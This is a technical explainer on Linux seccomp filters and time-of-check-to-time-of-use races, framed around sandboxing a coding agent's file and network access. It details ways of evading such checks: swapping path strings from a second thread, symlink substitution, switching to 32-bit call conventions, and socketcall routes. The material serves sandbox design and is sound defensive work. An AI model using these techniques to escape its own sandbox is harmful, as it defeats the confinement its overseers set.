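# Limits of seccomp argument checking and time-of-check-to-time-of-use races in system-call monitors

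## System calls, their arguments and where a monitor can stand

A system call is a request from a program to the operating-system kernel, the software that controls a machine's files, network connections and running programs. An ordinary program cannot write to a disk by itself, so it uses system calls to have the kernel open, write to or delete a file. The kernel either does so or returns an error. Because almost everything a program can do to the rest of the machine goes through system calls, many sandboxes, including some for AI agents, check calls before the kernel executes them. This technique is called interposition. Linux has a built-in facility for it, seccomp, and some sandboxes add a monitor that runs as a separate program.

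MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025), a set of notes for an operating-systems course, explains that the system-call boundary is appealing because it already exists and already protects files, the network and other processes. Nobody has to rewrite the confined program, and the monitor can ignore whatever that program does to its own memory. The main difficulty, according to the notes, is that the call does not contain all the information needed to judge it. A file name, for example, reaches the kernel only as the address in memory where the name begins. A monitor can fetch the name from that address, but the name may change before the kernel fetches it.

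### A policy and an adversary

Suppose Ana runs a coding agent on her computer, under her own user account, and wants to enforce two rules. The agent may write only under `/work/project`, and it may not read her SSH keys, the private files in `/home/ana/.ssh` that she uses to log in to other machines.

Ordinary file permissions enforce neither rule. The kernel compares the calling process's user ID with the file's owner, and the agent's processes run under Ana's user ID, so they get Ana's access. The MIT notes trace this to Unix's origins in time-sharing. Unix permissions keep a user's programs away from other users' data but not from that user's own data.

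Both rules apply to files, whatever names a program uses to reach them. For example, the path `/work/project/../../home/ana/.ssh/config` begins with the permitted directory but leads outside it. Writing also includes creating directories and renaming, truncating and deleting files, which programs do through separate system calls, each with its own path arguments. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls*, an account of building the Janus sandbox, points out that even a program with no permission to open files can create one by crashing, because the kernel may then save a core dump.

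The adversary is any code the agent runs, whatever the model intends: scripts the model has just generated, packages it installs, and the build tools that come with them. The MIT notes describe a similar, older case. The Netscape browser handed PostScript documents to a viewer, ghostscript, which allowed a document to read and write other files and to start processes. The user trusted the viewer, but whoever wrote the document controlled what the viewer did. Likewise, when Ana's agent installs and runs a package, the package's author controls a process running with Ana's user ID. The policy permits that process to start threads, rename directories inside the project and create links there. The only assumption in Ana's favour is that the process cannot alter the kernel or the monitor.

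### One call, from registers to file descriptor

A script started by the agent saves its results in `/work/project/out/report.txt`. In C, the programmer would open this file with `open()`. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)* page, the GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, has implemented `open()` with the `openat` system call since version 2.26. This call takes a starting directory, a path, a set of flags (including those that select reading or writing) and, for a new file, its permissions.

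The library first loads these values into registers, slots inside the processor that each hold one number. The Linux manual's *syscall(2)* page lists which register carries what on each type of processor. On x86-64, the architecture of most PCs and servers, there is room for six arguments, of which `openat` uses four:

| Register | Purpose | Value in this call |
|---|---|---|
| `eax` | number of the system call | 257, for `openat` |
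| `rdi` | starting directory | −100, a code for the current working directory |
| `rsi` | path | the memory address at which the string begins |
| `rdx` | flags | write access; create the file if it is missing |
| `r10` | permissions of a new file | the owner may read and write |

The starting directory, the flags and the permissions are register arguments, so the registers hold their full values. The path is a pointer argument. Its string has 28 characters and a register holds only eight bytes, so the register contains the string's address instead. A check limited to the registers can establish that the script has requested write access, but not for which path.

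A special instruction then switches the processor into kernel mode. As Garfinkel explains, the kernel's entry code copies the registers immediately but leaves the data behind a pointer in the program's memory until the code for that call needs it. Linux copies a path in the function `getname_flags`, in *linux/fs/namei.c*. One reason for the copy, according to a comment in that file, is to "reduce some races". Once the kernel has its copy, the program can overwrite the original string without affecting the lookup.

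The kernel has sometimes read a path more than once. Nine patches in Viro, in *[RFC PATCH v3 00/59] struct filename work*, a series from December 2025, dealt with calls such as `chdir`, `chroot` and `truncate`, which had fetched the string from the program's memory again whenever they retried a lookup. Work from the series appears in the Linux kernel commit log among the changes for version 7.0. Rereading did not weaken the kernel's own permission checks, since each retry repeated them, but an outside monitor that had approved the first reading could miss a later change to the path. Viro also describes how the kernel may have to keep its copy for later use with io_uring, an interface for queuing operations that the kernel performs later. The kernel copies the path when the program submits the request, and the program may already have put something else at the old address by the time a kernel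 thread opens the file.

The kernel then resolves the path, turning the string into a file, as the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page describes. If the path begins with a slash, the kernel starts from the process's root directory, and `openat` ignores its starting-directory argument. Otherwise, the kernel starts from the current working directory or the directory that the argument specifies. For the script's path, the kernel looks up `work` in the root directory, then `project` in `work`, then `out` in `project`, and requires permission to search the directory at each stage. The component `..` leads to the parent directory. The rules are looser for the last component, `report.txt`, because the call may be about to create it.

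Any of these components may be a symbolic link, a small file whose content is another path. If `out` is a symbolic link to `/home/ana/.ssh`, the kernel follows it and continues the walk there. The string in the script's call is the same whether or not `out` is a link. One link can lead to another, and the kernel follows at most 40 in a single lookup.

Other processes can rearrange the directories while the kernel walks a path. Brown gives an extreme case in *Pathname lookup*, part of the kernel's documentation. One process looks up `a/b/..`, which should lead back to `a`, while another renames `a/b` to `a/c/b`. If the rename happens after the first process has reached `b`, `..` takes it to the new parent, and the lookup ends successfully in `a/c`. The kernel has locks that protect a single name or directory during a step, and it detects some renames and tries again, but it does not freeze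 the whole path for the whole lookup.

If the walk succeeds and the permissions allow it, the kernel opens the file and returns a file descriptor in register `rax`. The descriptor is the lowest unused index in the process's table of open files. Later calls such as `read` and `write` take the descriptor instead of a path. The descriptor keeps referring to the file that the kernel opened, even if someone deletes the path or makes it refer to another file. A monitor can therefore check `openat` and then let reads and writes on open descriptors through, as the MIT notes suggest. But if it wrongly allows an `openat` call, the process can keep using the file for as long as the descriptor stays open.

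### Memory that changes during a call

A system call holds up only the thread that made it. Threads are separate lines of execution inside one process, and they share its global memory, according to the Linux manual's *pthreads(7)* page. Each thread has its own stack for local variables, but the stacks lie in the same address space, so other threads can write to them. While one thread waits in the kernel or for a monitor's answer, a second thread can run on another processor core and change the bytes that the first thread's pointer argument refers to. A single-core machine offers fewer opportunities for this, but the kernel may still run the second thread whenever the first has to wait, for instance for a disk.

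Separate processes can do the same if they share memory. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *CLONE(2)* page, a program creating a new process can choose whether the two share an address space and a table of file descriptors. Garfinkel also mentions memory regions that processes agree to share, and debugging interfaces that let one process write into another's memory. Threads usually share a current working directory too, so one thread can change where another's relative path starts.

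Janus did not support multithreaded programs. That restriction was tolerable in 2003, when, according to Garfinkel, relatively few Linux applications used threads. A sandbox for a coding agent can hardly impose it, because Node.js, Java and the Go compiler all normally run several threads, so the presence of a second thread is not evidence of malicious behavior.

### Where a check can stand

The easiest place to put a check is the library function that the program calls, `open()` in this case. A check there cannot stop hostile code, which can tamper with the library in their shared memory or bypass it by executing the system-call instruction directly.

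Most interposition systems therefore act where the call enters the kernel. In Janus, a kernel module catches a sensitive call such as `open`, puts the calling process to sleep and notifies a separate program that holds the policy. That program requests the details of the call, decides whether to allow it and reports the decision to the module. If the call is allowed, the kernel resumes it normally; otherwise, the process receives an error. The kernel copies the path and walks it only after the decision.

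A check can also run deeper in the kernel, after the kernel has found the file. Janus kept its policy program outside the kernel because, according to the MIT notes, a sandbox inside the kernel seemed hard to deploy, needed an administrator to install it and might have bugs of its own. Linux, Windows and macOS have since added sandboxing mechanisms to their kernels, partly to avoid the problems that Garfinkel ran into.

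Security engineers measure such designs against the reference monitor, a component that rules on every access a program makes to a protected resource. James P. Anderson set out three conditions for one in a 1972 study for the US Air Force: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test. Watson writes in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* that wrappers, pieces of kernel code that run just before and just after a system call, only "appear to meet these criteria". They have the kernel's protection, run on every call, and require no complex changes to the kernel. A diagram of a wrapper between processes and kernel services looks just like one of a reference monitor between consumers and resources, but Watson, who defeated three wrapper systems in experiments, calls the resemblance misleading.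 The wrapper fetches a pointer argument from the program's memory, and the kernel later fetches it again. If the memory changes in between, the kernel may carry out a different call from the one the wrapper checked. A monitor in a separate process has the same weakness if it reads a pathname argument and then lets the kernel continue with the original call.

A time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, or TOCTOU race, occurs when something changes after a check has relied on it and before the system uses it. In Garfinkel's outline, the monitor permits an operation whose effect depends on shared state, the state changes so that the operation would now break the policy, and the kernel performs the operation. In Ana's case, the monitor reads `/work/project/out/report.txt` and approves the call. A second thread then overwrites the string with a path outside the project, or replaces the directory `out`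 with a symbolic link to `/home/ana/.ssh`. The kernel resolves the path after the change and opens a file for writing where the agent has no right to write. The second thread cannot change the flags in `rdx` this way, because the monitor and the kernel both use the copy of the registers that the kernel made on entry.

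## What a seccomp filter receives and how it decides

Seccomp, short for "secure computing", applies its rules inside the kernel, without waking a separate monitor. It dates from Linux 2.6.12 in 2005, according to Kerrisk's *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface* (2015). The first version had one fixed policy, now known as strict mode. A process in strict mode can read and write through descriptors it already has, exit, and return from a signal handler. The kernel kills it if it makes any other system call. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* page recommends strict mode for number-crunching programs that run untrusted byte code. A coding agent in strict mode could do almost nothing, since it could not open a file or start a program.

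In January 2012, Drewry's *dynamic seccomp policies (using BPF filters)* proposed letting each program supply its own rules, to reduce the kernel's attack surface, the kernel code that a compromised program can reach and exploit. Drewry had first tried to build on ftrace, the kernel's tracing facility, whose filters can match strings. He concluded that string matching was "excellent for tracing, but horrible for system call interposition", because a race could bypass any policy that relied on it. His new design used BPF, the Berkeley Packet Filter, a small language in which programs could already tell the kernel which network packets they wanted. Linux has had this filter mode on x86 since version 3.5, released in 2012, according to Cook's *seccomp update* (2015), which lists Chrome, OpenSSH and systemd among the early users.

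The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* page says that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It is a tool for sandbox developers, who need other mechanisms to restrict what a program may do with particular data.

### The data a filter receives

When a process with a filter makes a system call, the kernel fills in a 64-byte structure, `seccomp_data`, and runs the filter on it. For the script that opens `/work/project/out/report.txt`, the structure contains the following:

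| Field | Offset in bytes | Meaning | Value in this call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nr` | 0 | number of the system call | 257, for `openat` |
| `arch` | 4 | processor architecture whose calling convention the program used | `0xC000003E`, for x86-64 |
| `instruction_pointer` | 8 | where in the program the call came from | an address in the C library |
| `args[0]` | 16 | starting directory | −100 |
| `args[1]` | 24 | path | the address of the string |
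| `args[2]` | 32 | flags | `0x41`: write access (`0x1`) and create (`0x40`) |
| `args[3]` | 40 | permissions of a new file | the owner may read and write |
| `args[4]`, `args[5]` | 48, 56 | not used by `openat` | whatever the registers held |

The first two fields take four bytes each, and the others take eight each. A short function in Arcangeli and Drewry's *linux/kernel/seccomp.c* copies the values from the registers that the kernel saved on entry. The filter can read the structure but not write to it, so it cannot change the call.

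A filter can use the instruction pointer to limit which part of a program may make a system call, for instance to only the C library. According to the Linux man-pages, a sandbox that relies on this check should also restrict `mmap` and `mprotect`, because a program could otherwise use them to rearrange its memory and get around it.

### The filter language

Seccomp uses classic BPF, the original form of BPF, which dates from 1992. *Seccomp* (Kerrisk, 2025) describes it as a simple virtual machine inside the kernel. Its main register, the accumulator, holds a 32-bit number. An instruction can load four bytes into the accumulator, do arithmetic on the value there, compare it with a constant and jump, or end the program by returning a value. The machine also has a second register and a small working memory, but neither keeps its contents between system calls.

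Before installing a filter, the kernel runs Arcangeli and Drewry's code, which checks each instruction and rejects the program if any is not on a fixed list. A filter can load call data only from a fixed offset in `seccomp_data`, and the offset must be a multiple of four and lie within the structure. The filter can therefore load the address in `args[1]` as a number, but it has no instruction for fetching what is stored at that address.

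Jumps can only go forward, so a filter cannot loop and always finishes. One filter can have at most 4,096 instructions, and all the filters on a thread together can have at most 32,768, counting four extra for each filter already installed.

Running a filter on every call takes time, so recent kernels keep a list of calls that the filter always allows. The kernel builds the list by working through the filter for each call number and architecture. If the filter reaches "allow" without loading any other data, the kernel can then skip it for that call. A filter that examines the flags of `openat` still has to run on every `openat` call.

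### Comparing 64-bit arguments

The arguments are 64 bits long but the accumulator holds only 32, so a filter has to compare a long argument in two halves. On x86-64, the lower half comes first in memory, so the lower half of `args[1]` is at offset 24 and the upper half is at offset 28.

To test whether two numbers are equal, the filter checks that both halves match. Testing which number is larger takes more care. Suppose a filter should refuse any `mmap` call that asks for more than 6 GiB of memory. The size is in `args[1]`, and 6 GiB is `0x180000000` in hexadecimal, so the upper half of the limit is 1 and the lower half is `0x80000000`. In the listing below, A is the accumulator:

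```
0  A = upper half of args[1]
1  if A > 1, refuse
2  if A = 1, continue; otherwise allow
3  A = lower half of args[1]
4  if A > 0x80000000, refuse; otherwise allow
```

The lower half matters only when the upper halves are equal. A filter that required each half to be within its own limit would wrongly refuse a request for 3 GiB, whose upper half is 0 and lower half is `0xC0000000`. Before version 2.4.0, libseccomp, a library that generates filters from simpler rules, produced incorrect less-than and greater-than comparisons for 64-bit arguments. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-9893 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the error might have allowed programs to bypass filters.

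A filter should ignore the upper half of some arguments. The flags of `openat` are a 32-bit integer, and the kernel discards the upper half of the register after the seccomp check. If a filter refused the flags value `0x41` by comparing all 64 bits, a program could evade the check by setting a bit in the upper half. The values would no longer match, so the filter would allow the call, and the kernel would open the file with flags `0x41`.

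### Return actions

A filter returns a 32-bit number. The upper 16 bits select an action, and the lower 16 can carry extra data, such as an error code. These are the actions in order of precedence, highest first:

| Action | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | blocks the call and kills the whole process |
| `KILL_THREAD` | blocks the call and kills only the calling thread |
| `TRAP` | blocks the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle |
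| `ERRNO` | blocks the call and returns an error code chosen by the filter |
| `USER_NOTIF` | suspends the call and asks a separate monitor how to answer it |
| `TRACE` | notifies a tracer, a process attached through the debugging interface `ptrace` |
| `LOG` | records the call and runs it |
| `ALLOW` | runs the call |

The full action names begin with `SECCOMP_RET_`. If a filter returns an action that the kernel does not recognise, current kernels kill the process. `ERRNO` is often the most practical way to refuse a call, because programs generally have error-handling code. `KILL_THREAD` is riskier in a multithreaded program because, according to the Linux man-pages, it is likely to leave the rest of the process in a permanently inconsistent state.

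### Stacking and inheritance

A thread can have several filters. On each call the kernel runs all of them, newest first, and uses the action with the highest precedence. Suppose the program that launches Ana's agent installs a filter that makes `ptrace` return an error. If a package then installs another filter that allows everything, `ptrace` still fails, because `ERRNO` outranks `ALLOW`. No system call removes a filter. Later filters can therefore add restrictions but cannot allow a call that an earlier filter refuses.

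New threads and child processes inherit the filters, and the filters stay in place when a process starts a different program with `execve`. If Ana's launcher installs a filter on itself before starting the agent, the filter will apply to every shell, compiler and package script the agent runs. The launcher should do this while it has only one thread, since a new filter normally applies only to the thread that installs it. Otherwise it can set the `TSYNC` flag, which makes the kernel give all the threads in the process the same filters, or report an error if it cannot.

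An ordinary user can install a filter only after setting `no_new_privs`, an attribute that a process can never unset. It stops the process and its descendants from gaining privileges by running a program such as `sudo`. Without this requirement, a user could install a malicious filter and then run a program that starts with administrator rights and gives them up by calling `setuid`. The filter could block that call but report success, and the program would continue with full rights.

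`USER_NOTIF` takes precedence over `TRACE`, so if the target in a tracer-based sandbox adds a filter that returns `USER_NOTIF`, the kernel no longer notifies the tracer. *Seccomp*, a checklist for reviewing sandboxes from the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends preventing the target from installing its own filters.

Because a process can never loosen its filters, the first one must allow every call the program will need later. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) says that most production applications install an overly permissive filter at startup and rarely change it. Developers often do not know exactly which calls their software makes, and dividing a program into parts with separate filters takes a lot of work.

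### A filter that allows openat only for reading

The filter below lets a program use `openat` to read files but not to write, create or empty them. It is for x86-64, and A is again the accumulator.

```
0  A = arch
1  if A = 0xC000003E (x86-64), continue; otherwise go to 9
2  A = nr
3  if A >= 0x40000000 (x32), go to 9; otherwise continue
4  if A = 257 (openat), continue; otherwise go to 8
5  A = lower half of args[2] (flags)
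6  if A AND 0x243 is not zero, continue; otherwise go to 8
7  return ERRNO, "permission denied"
8  return ALLOW
9  return KILL_PROCESS
```

Lines 0 to 3 make sure that the call number means what the filter expects. Line 4 picks out `openat`, and line 5 loads its flags. Line 6 uses a mask: the AND operation keeps only the bits that are set in both numbers, so the result is zero if none of the forbidden flags is present. The mask `0x243` combines four flags:

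| Flag | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `O_WRONLY` | `0x1` | opens the file for writing only |
| `O_RDWR` | `0x2` | opens the file for reading and writing |
| `O_CREAT` | `0x40` | creates the file if it is missing |
| `O_TRUNC` | `0x200` | empties the file if it exists |

`O_RDONLY`, the flag for opening a file only to read it, has the value 0, so there is no reading bit to test and the filter has to check that the writing bits are absent. Requiring the flags to equal 0 would be too strict, because programs often add harmless flags such as `O_CLOEXEC`, which closes the descriptor when the process starts another program.

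Checking only the two writing bits misses calls that change the disk without asking for write access. If a program combines `O_RDONLY` with `O_CREAT`, the kernel can create an empty file and open it for reading. If it combines `O_RDONLY` with `O_TRUNC` and the user has permission to write to the file, Linux empties the file, even though the resulting descriptor can only be used for reading. The mask doesn't need a separate bit for `O_TMPFILE`, the flag for unnamed temporary files, because Linux accepts it only together with write access.

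The filter is adapted from Kerrisk's teaching example, *seccomp/seccomp_control_open.c*. His version kills the process if `O_CREAT` is set and returns an error if either writing bit is set, but it does not test `O_TRUNC`. His test program tries to open an existing file four times. Under the filter, the read-only attempt succeeds, the write-only and read-write attempts return errors, and the attempt with `O_CREAT` ends the process.

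In the script's call, the flags are `0x41`, so the AND in line 6 gives `0x41` and the call fails. Ana's policy would have allowed it, since the file is inside the project. If the script opens her private SSH key for reading, the AND gives zero and the filter allows the call, although her policy forbids it.

Line 8 also allows every call other than `openat`, including older calls such as `open` and `creat` and the newer `openat2`, which reads its flags from memory. A sandbox can block these by adding a second filter that allows only listed calls. The list would include `openat` but omit these alternatives and any calls that rename, delete or truncate files by name. The kernel would then run an `openat` call only if both filters allowed it.

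### Why the architecture comes first

A 64-bit program on an x86-64 machine can also make system calls using the 32-bit convention, which numbers them differently. For example, 295 is `openat` in the 32-bit table but `preadv`, which reads from an already open file, in the 64-bit table. Without the check in line 1, a program could make a 32-bit `openat` call with any flags, and the filter would allow it because 295 is not 257, the 64-bit number for `openat`.

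Strict mode once had a bug of this kind. NVD's *CVE-2009-0835 Detail* describes how, in Linux 2.6.28.7 and earlier, a process could switch system-call conventions and have a permitted call number run as `stat` or `chmod`. For example, number 15 in the 64-bit table returns from a signal handler, which strict mode permits, but in the 32-bit table it is `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions.

The architecture field does not distinguish every convention. x32, which uses the 64-bit instruction set with 32-bit addresses, has the same `arch` value as ordinary x86-64, but its call numbers have an extra bit set, `0x40000000`, and line 3 rejects calls with that bit. The filter also kills any ordinary 32-bit program. If Ana needed to run one, she would have to add a separate set of rules with the 32-bit call numbers.

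### Why register values do not race

Watson calls a race syntactic if an argument's bytes in memory change between the check and the use. Arguments passed in registers are not vulnerable to this race, however long the check takes, because the filter and the kernel both read the saved registers, which other threads cannot change.

A tracer can change the saved registers after the filter has run. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel does not repeat the seccomp check after notifying a tracer, but according to the Linux man-pages, this was true only before Linux 4.8. The code in Arcangeli and Drewry's *linux/kernel/seccomp.c* supports the man-pages, because the kernel reloads all the registers once the tracer has finished and runs the filters again.

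The kernel protects only the number passed as the argument. If that number is a file descriptor, another thread can still close the descriptor and make the same number refer to a different file.

### Rules that registers support

Many useful rules need only register values. The first argument of `socket` is the address family, which is 1 for connections within the machine, 2 for IPv4 and 10 for IPv6. A filter that allows only family 1 stops an agent from creating internet sockets but still lets programs on the machine communicate with one another. The agent could still use an internet socket that it inherited or that another process passed to it. The filter also needs the architecture check, because 32-bit x86 programs can create sockets through `socketcall`, which reads the address family from memory.

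`clone`, which creates processes and threads, takes its flags in a register, so a filter can allow ordinary threads but refuse `CLONE_NEWUSER`. That flag gives the new process its own set of user IDs and privileges and exposes more kernel code to it. The filter must also check `unshare`, which can do the same for an existing process. The newer `clone3` keeps its flags in memory, which the filter can't read, so Trail of Bits recommend refusing it with `ENOSYS`, the error for a call that does not exist. Programs then fall back to `clone`.

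Other rules deny a call regardless of its arguments. They often block `finit_module`, which loads code into the kernel, and `kexec_file_load`, which loads a new kernel to replace the running one. Trail of Bits also advises blocking the io_uring calls, because a program can use io_uring to perform operations that its filter never checks.

Anyone writing a seccomp filter needs to know which system calls a program actually makes. For instance, the C library's `fork()` function uses `clone`, so a filter that blocks only the `fork` system call does not stop it. On many systems, programs can read the time without making a system call, so a rule against `clock_gettime` does not stop those reads.

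The Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing the calls to allow rather than the calls to deny. Linux 6.6, for example, added `fchmodat2`, another way to change a file's permissions. A deny list written before then would let `fchmodat2` through, even if the list included `chmod`, `fchmod` and `fchmodat`, whereas an allow list would block it until someone added it.

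## What a seccomp filter cannot see: pointed-to data and earlier calls

A program can use the same piece of memory for every path it opens. Suppose Ana's agent installs a package, and a script in that package stores `/work/project/README.md` in a buffer and opens the file for reading. The script then writes `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the path of Ana's private key, into the same buffer and runs the same line of code again. Ana's policy permits the first call and forbids the second. The filter receives this data:

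| Field | Opening the README | Opening the SSH key |
|---|---|---|
| `nr` | 257, for `openat` | 257, for `openat` |
| `arch` | x86-64 | x86-64 |
| `instruction_pointer` | `0x7f3a1c0fe2b4` | `0x7f3a1c0fe2b4` |
| `args[0]`, starting directory | −100 | −100 |
| `args[1]`, address of the path | `0x7ffd20001000` | `0x7ffd20001000` |
| `args[2]`, flags | 0, read only | 0, read only |
| `args[3]`, permissions of a new file | 0 | 0 |

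The two unused arguments hold whatever was left in the registers, and a hostile program can easily make them match too. The calls differ only in the bytes at `0x7ffd20001000`, which `seccomp_data` does not include.

### Why no filter can separate the two calls

The action a filter returns depends only on the 64 bytes of `seccomp_data`. Those bytes are identical for the two calls, so the filter returns the same action for both. Installing more filters makes no difference, because each of them also returns the same action for both calls.

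So without a monitor, any filter must either allow both calls, which permits a violation, or refuse both, which stops the agent from reading a file that Ana lets it read. The filter could instead return `USER_NOTIF` for both, but then a monitor has to tell them apart.

The same reasoning applies to whole runs of a program. If two runs start with the same filters and make the same calls with the same register values in the same order, they get the same verdicts, even if the strings in memory or the symbolic links on disk differ. A filter can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule never requires different verdicts for calls with identical `seccomp_data`.

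A more powerful filter language would not help if the filter still received the same input. The Linux kernel's developers restricted that input on purpose, and the kernel documentation describes the ban on following pointers as protection against TOCTOU races.

Sandboxes can rarely refuse all calls that take file paths, because almost every program has to open its libraries before it can do anything. They therefore tend to allow `openat`. For example, containerd runs containers, which are groups of processes that have their own view of the file system but share the host's kernel. Its default profile allows `openat` without checking any of its arguments. Of the several hundred calls the profile lists, it checks arguments for only three: `socket`, `personality` and `clone`.

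### Docker's attempt to block one kind of socket

Docker, the container software, encountered both kinds of failure within weeks in 2026. On April 29, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface. Any program that could create an `AF_ALG` socket, which gives access to that interface, could alter the cached contents of files it was only allowed to read (Docker, 2026). All the containers on a machine share that cache with the host.

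A filter can refuse `AF_ALG` in a `socket` call. The older `socketcall`, which 32-bit x86 programs can use instead, handles many socket operations under one call number. One register holds a code for the operation, such as creating a socket or connecting it, and another holds the address of an array containing the operation's arguments. When a program creates a socket, the address family is in that array. The filter cannot read the array, so it can tell that a program is creating a socket but not whether it is an `AF_ALG` socket or an ordinary internet socket.

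Docker Engine 29.4.2 blocked `socketcall` entirely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs in containers, including the game tools SteamCMD and Wine. The Go runtime uses `socketcall` in every program built for 32-bit x86, and older versions of the GNU C library use it too. Docker's developers had assumed that only old programs still needed the call, because Linux has offered 32-bit programs a direct `socket` call since version 4.3.

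Version 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again, so seccomp no longer blocked that route to `AF_ALG`. A 64-bit program can also take this route by switching to the 32-bit calling convention. Docker moved the rule to AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security modules that can check the address family when the kernel creates the socket, whichever system call the program used. On a host that runs neither module, Docker still cannot block the `socketcall` route, and only a patched kernel removes the flaw.

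Docker had withdrawn an earlier rule for the same reason, in Cormack's *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*. For users who wanted that rule, Cormack recommended blocking all 32-bit system calls and then filtering `socket`.

### Comparing addresses instead of strings

A filter could load the address in `args[1]` as a number and compare it with the address of an approved string. This check fails in the example above because the strings for the README and the key have the same address. The program controls what is stored at that address, so a match doesn't show that the string is the approved one.

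Tor, the anonymity software, nevertheless used such comparisons in its own sandbox. According to the Tor Project bug report *Seccomp filter incorrectly tries to act on strings, allowing sandbox bypass*, the filter checks only the pointer, and the rules worked only because compilers store identical strings once, so the path in the rules and the path Tor later passed to `open` had the same address.

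A Tor developer who signs as nickm replied that the code did more than that. Tor keeps the approved strings in read-only memory, and its filter is meant to block the calls that could make that memory writable, unmap it or move it. If the filter blocks every way of changing or replacing the memory, an approved address always points to an approved string.

This can work for a program that confines itself and knows its files in advance. Ana's launcher cannot use it, because `execve` replaces the process's memory when the agent starts, including any strings the launcher had prepared. The agent also opens files whose names it learns only while running, such as the sources of a project it has just downloaded. Even an unchanged path string leads to a different file if someone replaces a directory in the path with a symbolic link.

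### How many system calls take pointers

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) counts the system calls in Linux 6.14 that take at least one pointer to the program's memory. It also counts how many of the calls in the attack signatures of Falco and Tracee, two tools that watch running systems for suspicious behavior, take such a pointer.

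| Set of system calls | Total | With a pointer argument | Pointer to a file name or handle | Pointer to a socket address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 6.14 | 407 | 282 (69%) | 96 | 8 |
| Falco signatures | 41 | 30 (73%) | 20 | 5 |
| Tracee signatures | 19 | 14 (74%) | 9 | 1 |

Houssel and colleagues studied tools that record what programs do. They counted pointers because a program can change the data a pointer refers to while a tool is recording the call. A seccomp filter does not receive the data that these pointers refer to.

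Filters can still be useful for some of the 69%. Most of the remaining pointers lead to buffers or to option structures for particular calls, and a sandbox seldom needs to examine the bytes in a `write` buffer. `openat` is among the 282, but a filter can check its flags because they are in a register. Calls without pointers can also be hard to judge. Falco's signatures include eleven calls without pointers, among them `fchmod`, which changes the permissions of an open file. Its registers hold the new permissions and a descriptor number, but the number alone does not identify the file.

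The figures for Falco and Tracee are more relevant to a sandbox, because security engineers chose the calls they cover for their role in attacks. Almost half of the calls in Falco's signatures take a file name or handle, compared with about a quarter of all Linux system calls.

### Paths, socket addresses, program arguments and ioctl data

Some calls give a filter almost nothing to check. `unlink`, which deletes a file, has a single argument, the address of the path. A filter can allow all deletions through `unlink` or none, but it cannot limit them to `/work/project`. The two arguments of `rename` are also addresses of paths.

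Network destinations are in memory too. When a program calls `connect`, the registers hold the socket's descriptor, a pointer to a structure and the structure's length. For an internet connection, the structure contains the IP address and port. If Ana wants her agent to reach only a package registry, a filter cannot enforce that at `connect`. It can only refuse all internet sockets when the program calls `socket`. A program can also give a destination with each message it sends. With `sendmsg`, a register holds a pointer to a structure, which contains a pointer to the destination.

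A filter also cannot read the path or arguments of a new program. `execve` takes the addresses of the program's path, a list of arguments and a list of environment variables, and each list entry is itself the address of a string. A filter therefore cannot allow `git status` and refuse `git push`, or even limit the agent to running `git`. Ana's launcher has to allow `execve` anyway, because it needs that call to start the agent.

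`ioctl` sends commands to devices and other special files. Its second argument, which is passed in a register, is a code for the command. The code `TIOCSTI` inserts a character into a terminal's input as if the user had typed it, which could let a confined program run commands in the shell that started it. A filter can refuse that code by comparing only the lower 32 bits of the argument, as with the flags of `openat`. The third argument is often the address of further data, whose layout depends on the command and the device. The filter can't read that data, so if a command is safe with some data and dangerous with other data, the filter has to allow or refuse it outright. The containerd profile allows `ioctl` with any command code.

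### Flags that moved into structures

Newer system calls have moved some data that filters could previously check into memory that filters cannot read. Edge (2020), in *Seccomp and deep argument inspection*, explains that kernel developers designed `clone3` and `openat2` to be easy to extend with new arguments. The program fills in a structure in its own memory and passes the structure's address and size. If an older program passes a shorter structure, the kernel treats the missing fields as zero, so older programs keep working after new fields are added.

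For `openat2`, the structure contains the flags, the permissions of a new file and options that control how the kernel resolves the path, so a filter cannot test the flags with the mask `0x243`, as it can for `openat`. `clone3` has only two arguments, the structure's address and its size. A call that starts an ordinary thread and a call that creates a new user namespace can therefore have identical register values.

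Filters often refuse such calls with `ENOSYS`. A different error can break programs, as happened with Docker. Its default profile had no rule for `clone3`, so runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, determined the error. For calls missing from a profile, runc returned `ENOSYS` only if their numbers were higher than any in the profile, on the assumption that such calls were newer than the profile. The number of `clone3` was not higher, so runc returned `EPERM`, "operation not permitted". According to the description of Docker's fix on GitHub, new versions of the GNU C library tried `clone3` first, switched to `clone` if they got `ENOSYS`, and treated any other error as fatal. As a result, programs using those versions in containers could not start threads.

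After the fix, Docker's profile returned `ENOSYS` for `clone3`, as containerd's does. A glibc mailing list contributor notes in Sourceware's *RFC: Disable clone3 for glibc 2.34* that the problem is general, because other programs also cannot tell from `EPERM` whether to fall back to an older call.

The method works only if an older call does the same job and takes its flags in registers. A program that uses `openat2` only to open a file can fall back to `openat`. But some programs use `openat2` for its path options, which `openat` lacks. One of these options can stop a lookup from leaving a given directory. Refusing `openat2` takes a safety feature away from those programs. containerd allows `openat2` without checking its arguments.

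### No memory of earlier calls

Suppose Ana wants to let her agent use the network only until it reads a secret. In one run, the agent opens the README and then creates an internet socket. In another, it opens the SSH key and then creates the same kind of socket. The two `socket` calls have identical registers, so the filter must return the same result for both. Rossi and colleagues describe a seccomp filter as "a stateless program", meaning that it keeps no information from one call to the next.

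Even if the filter had a record of earlier calls, it could not enforce this rule, because the two `openat` calls can have identical registers and the filter could not distinguish the secret file from the other one. A filter also cannot enforce rules that need only a record of earlier calls, such as a limit of 50 new processes or a ban on network calls after the first call to `openat`.

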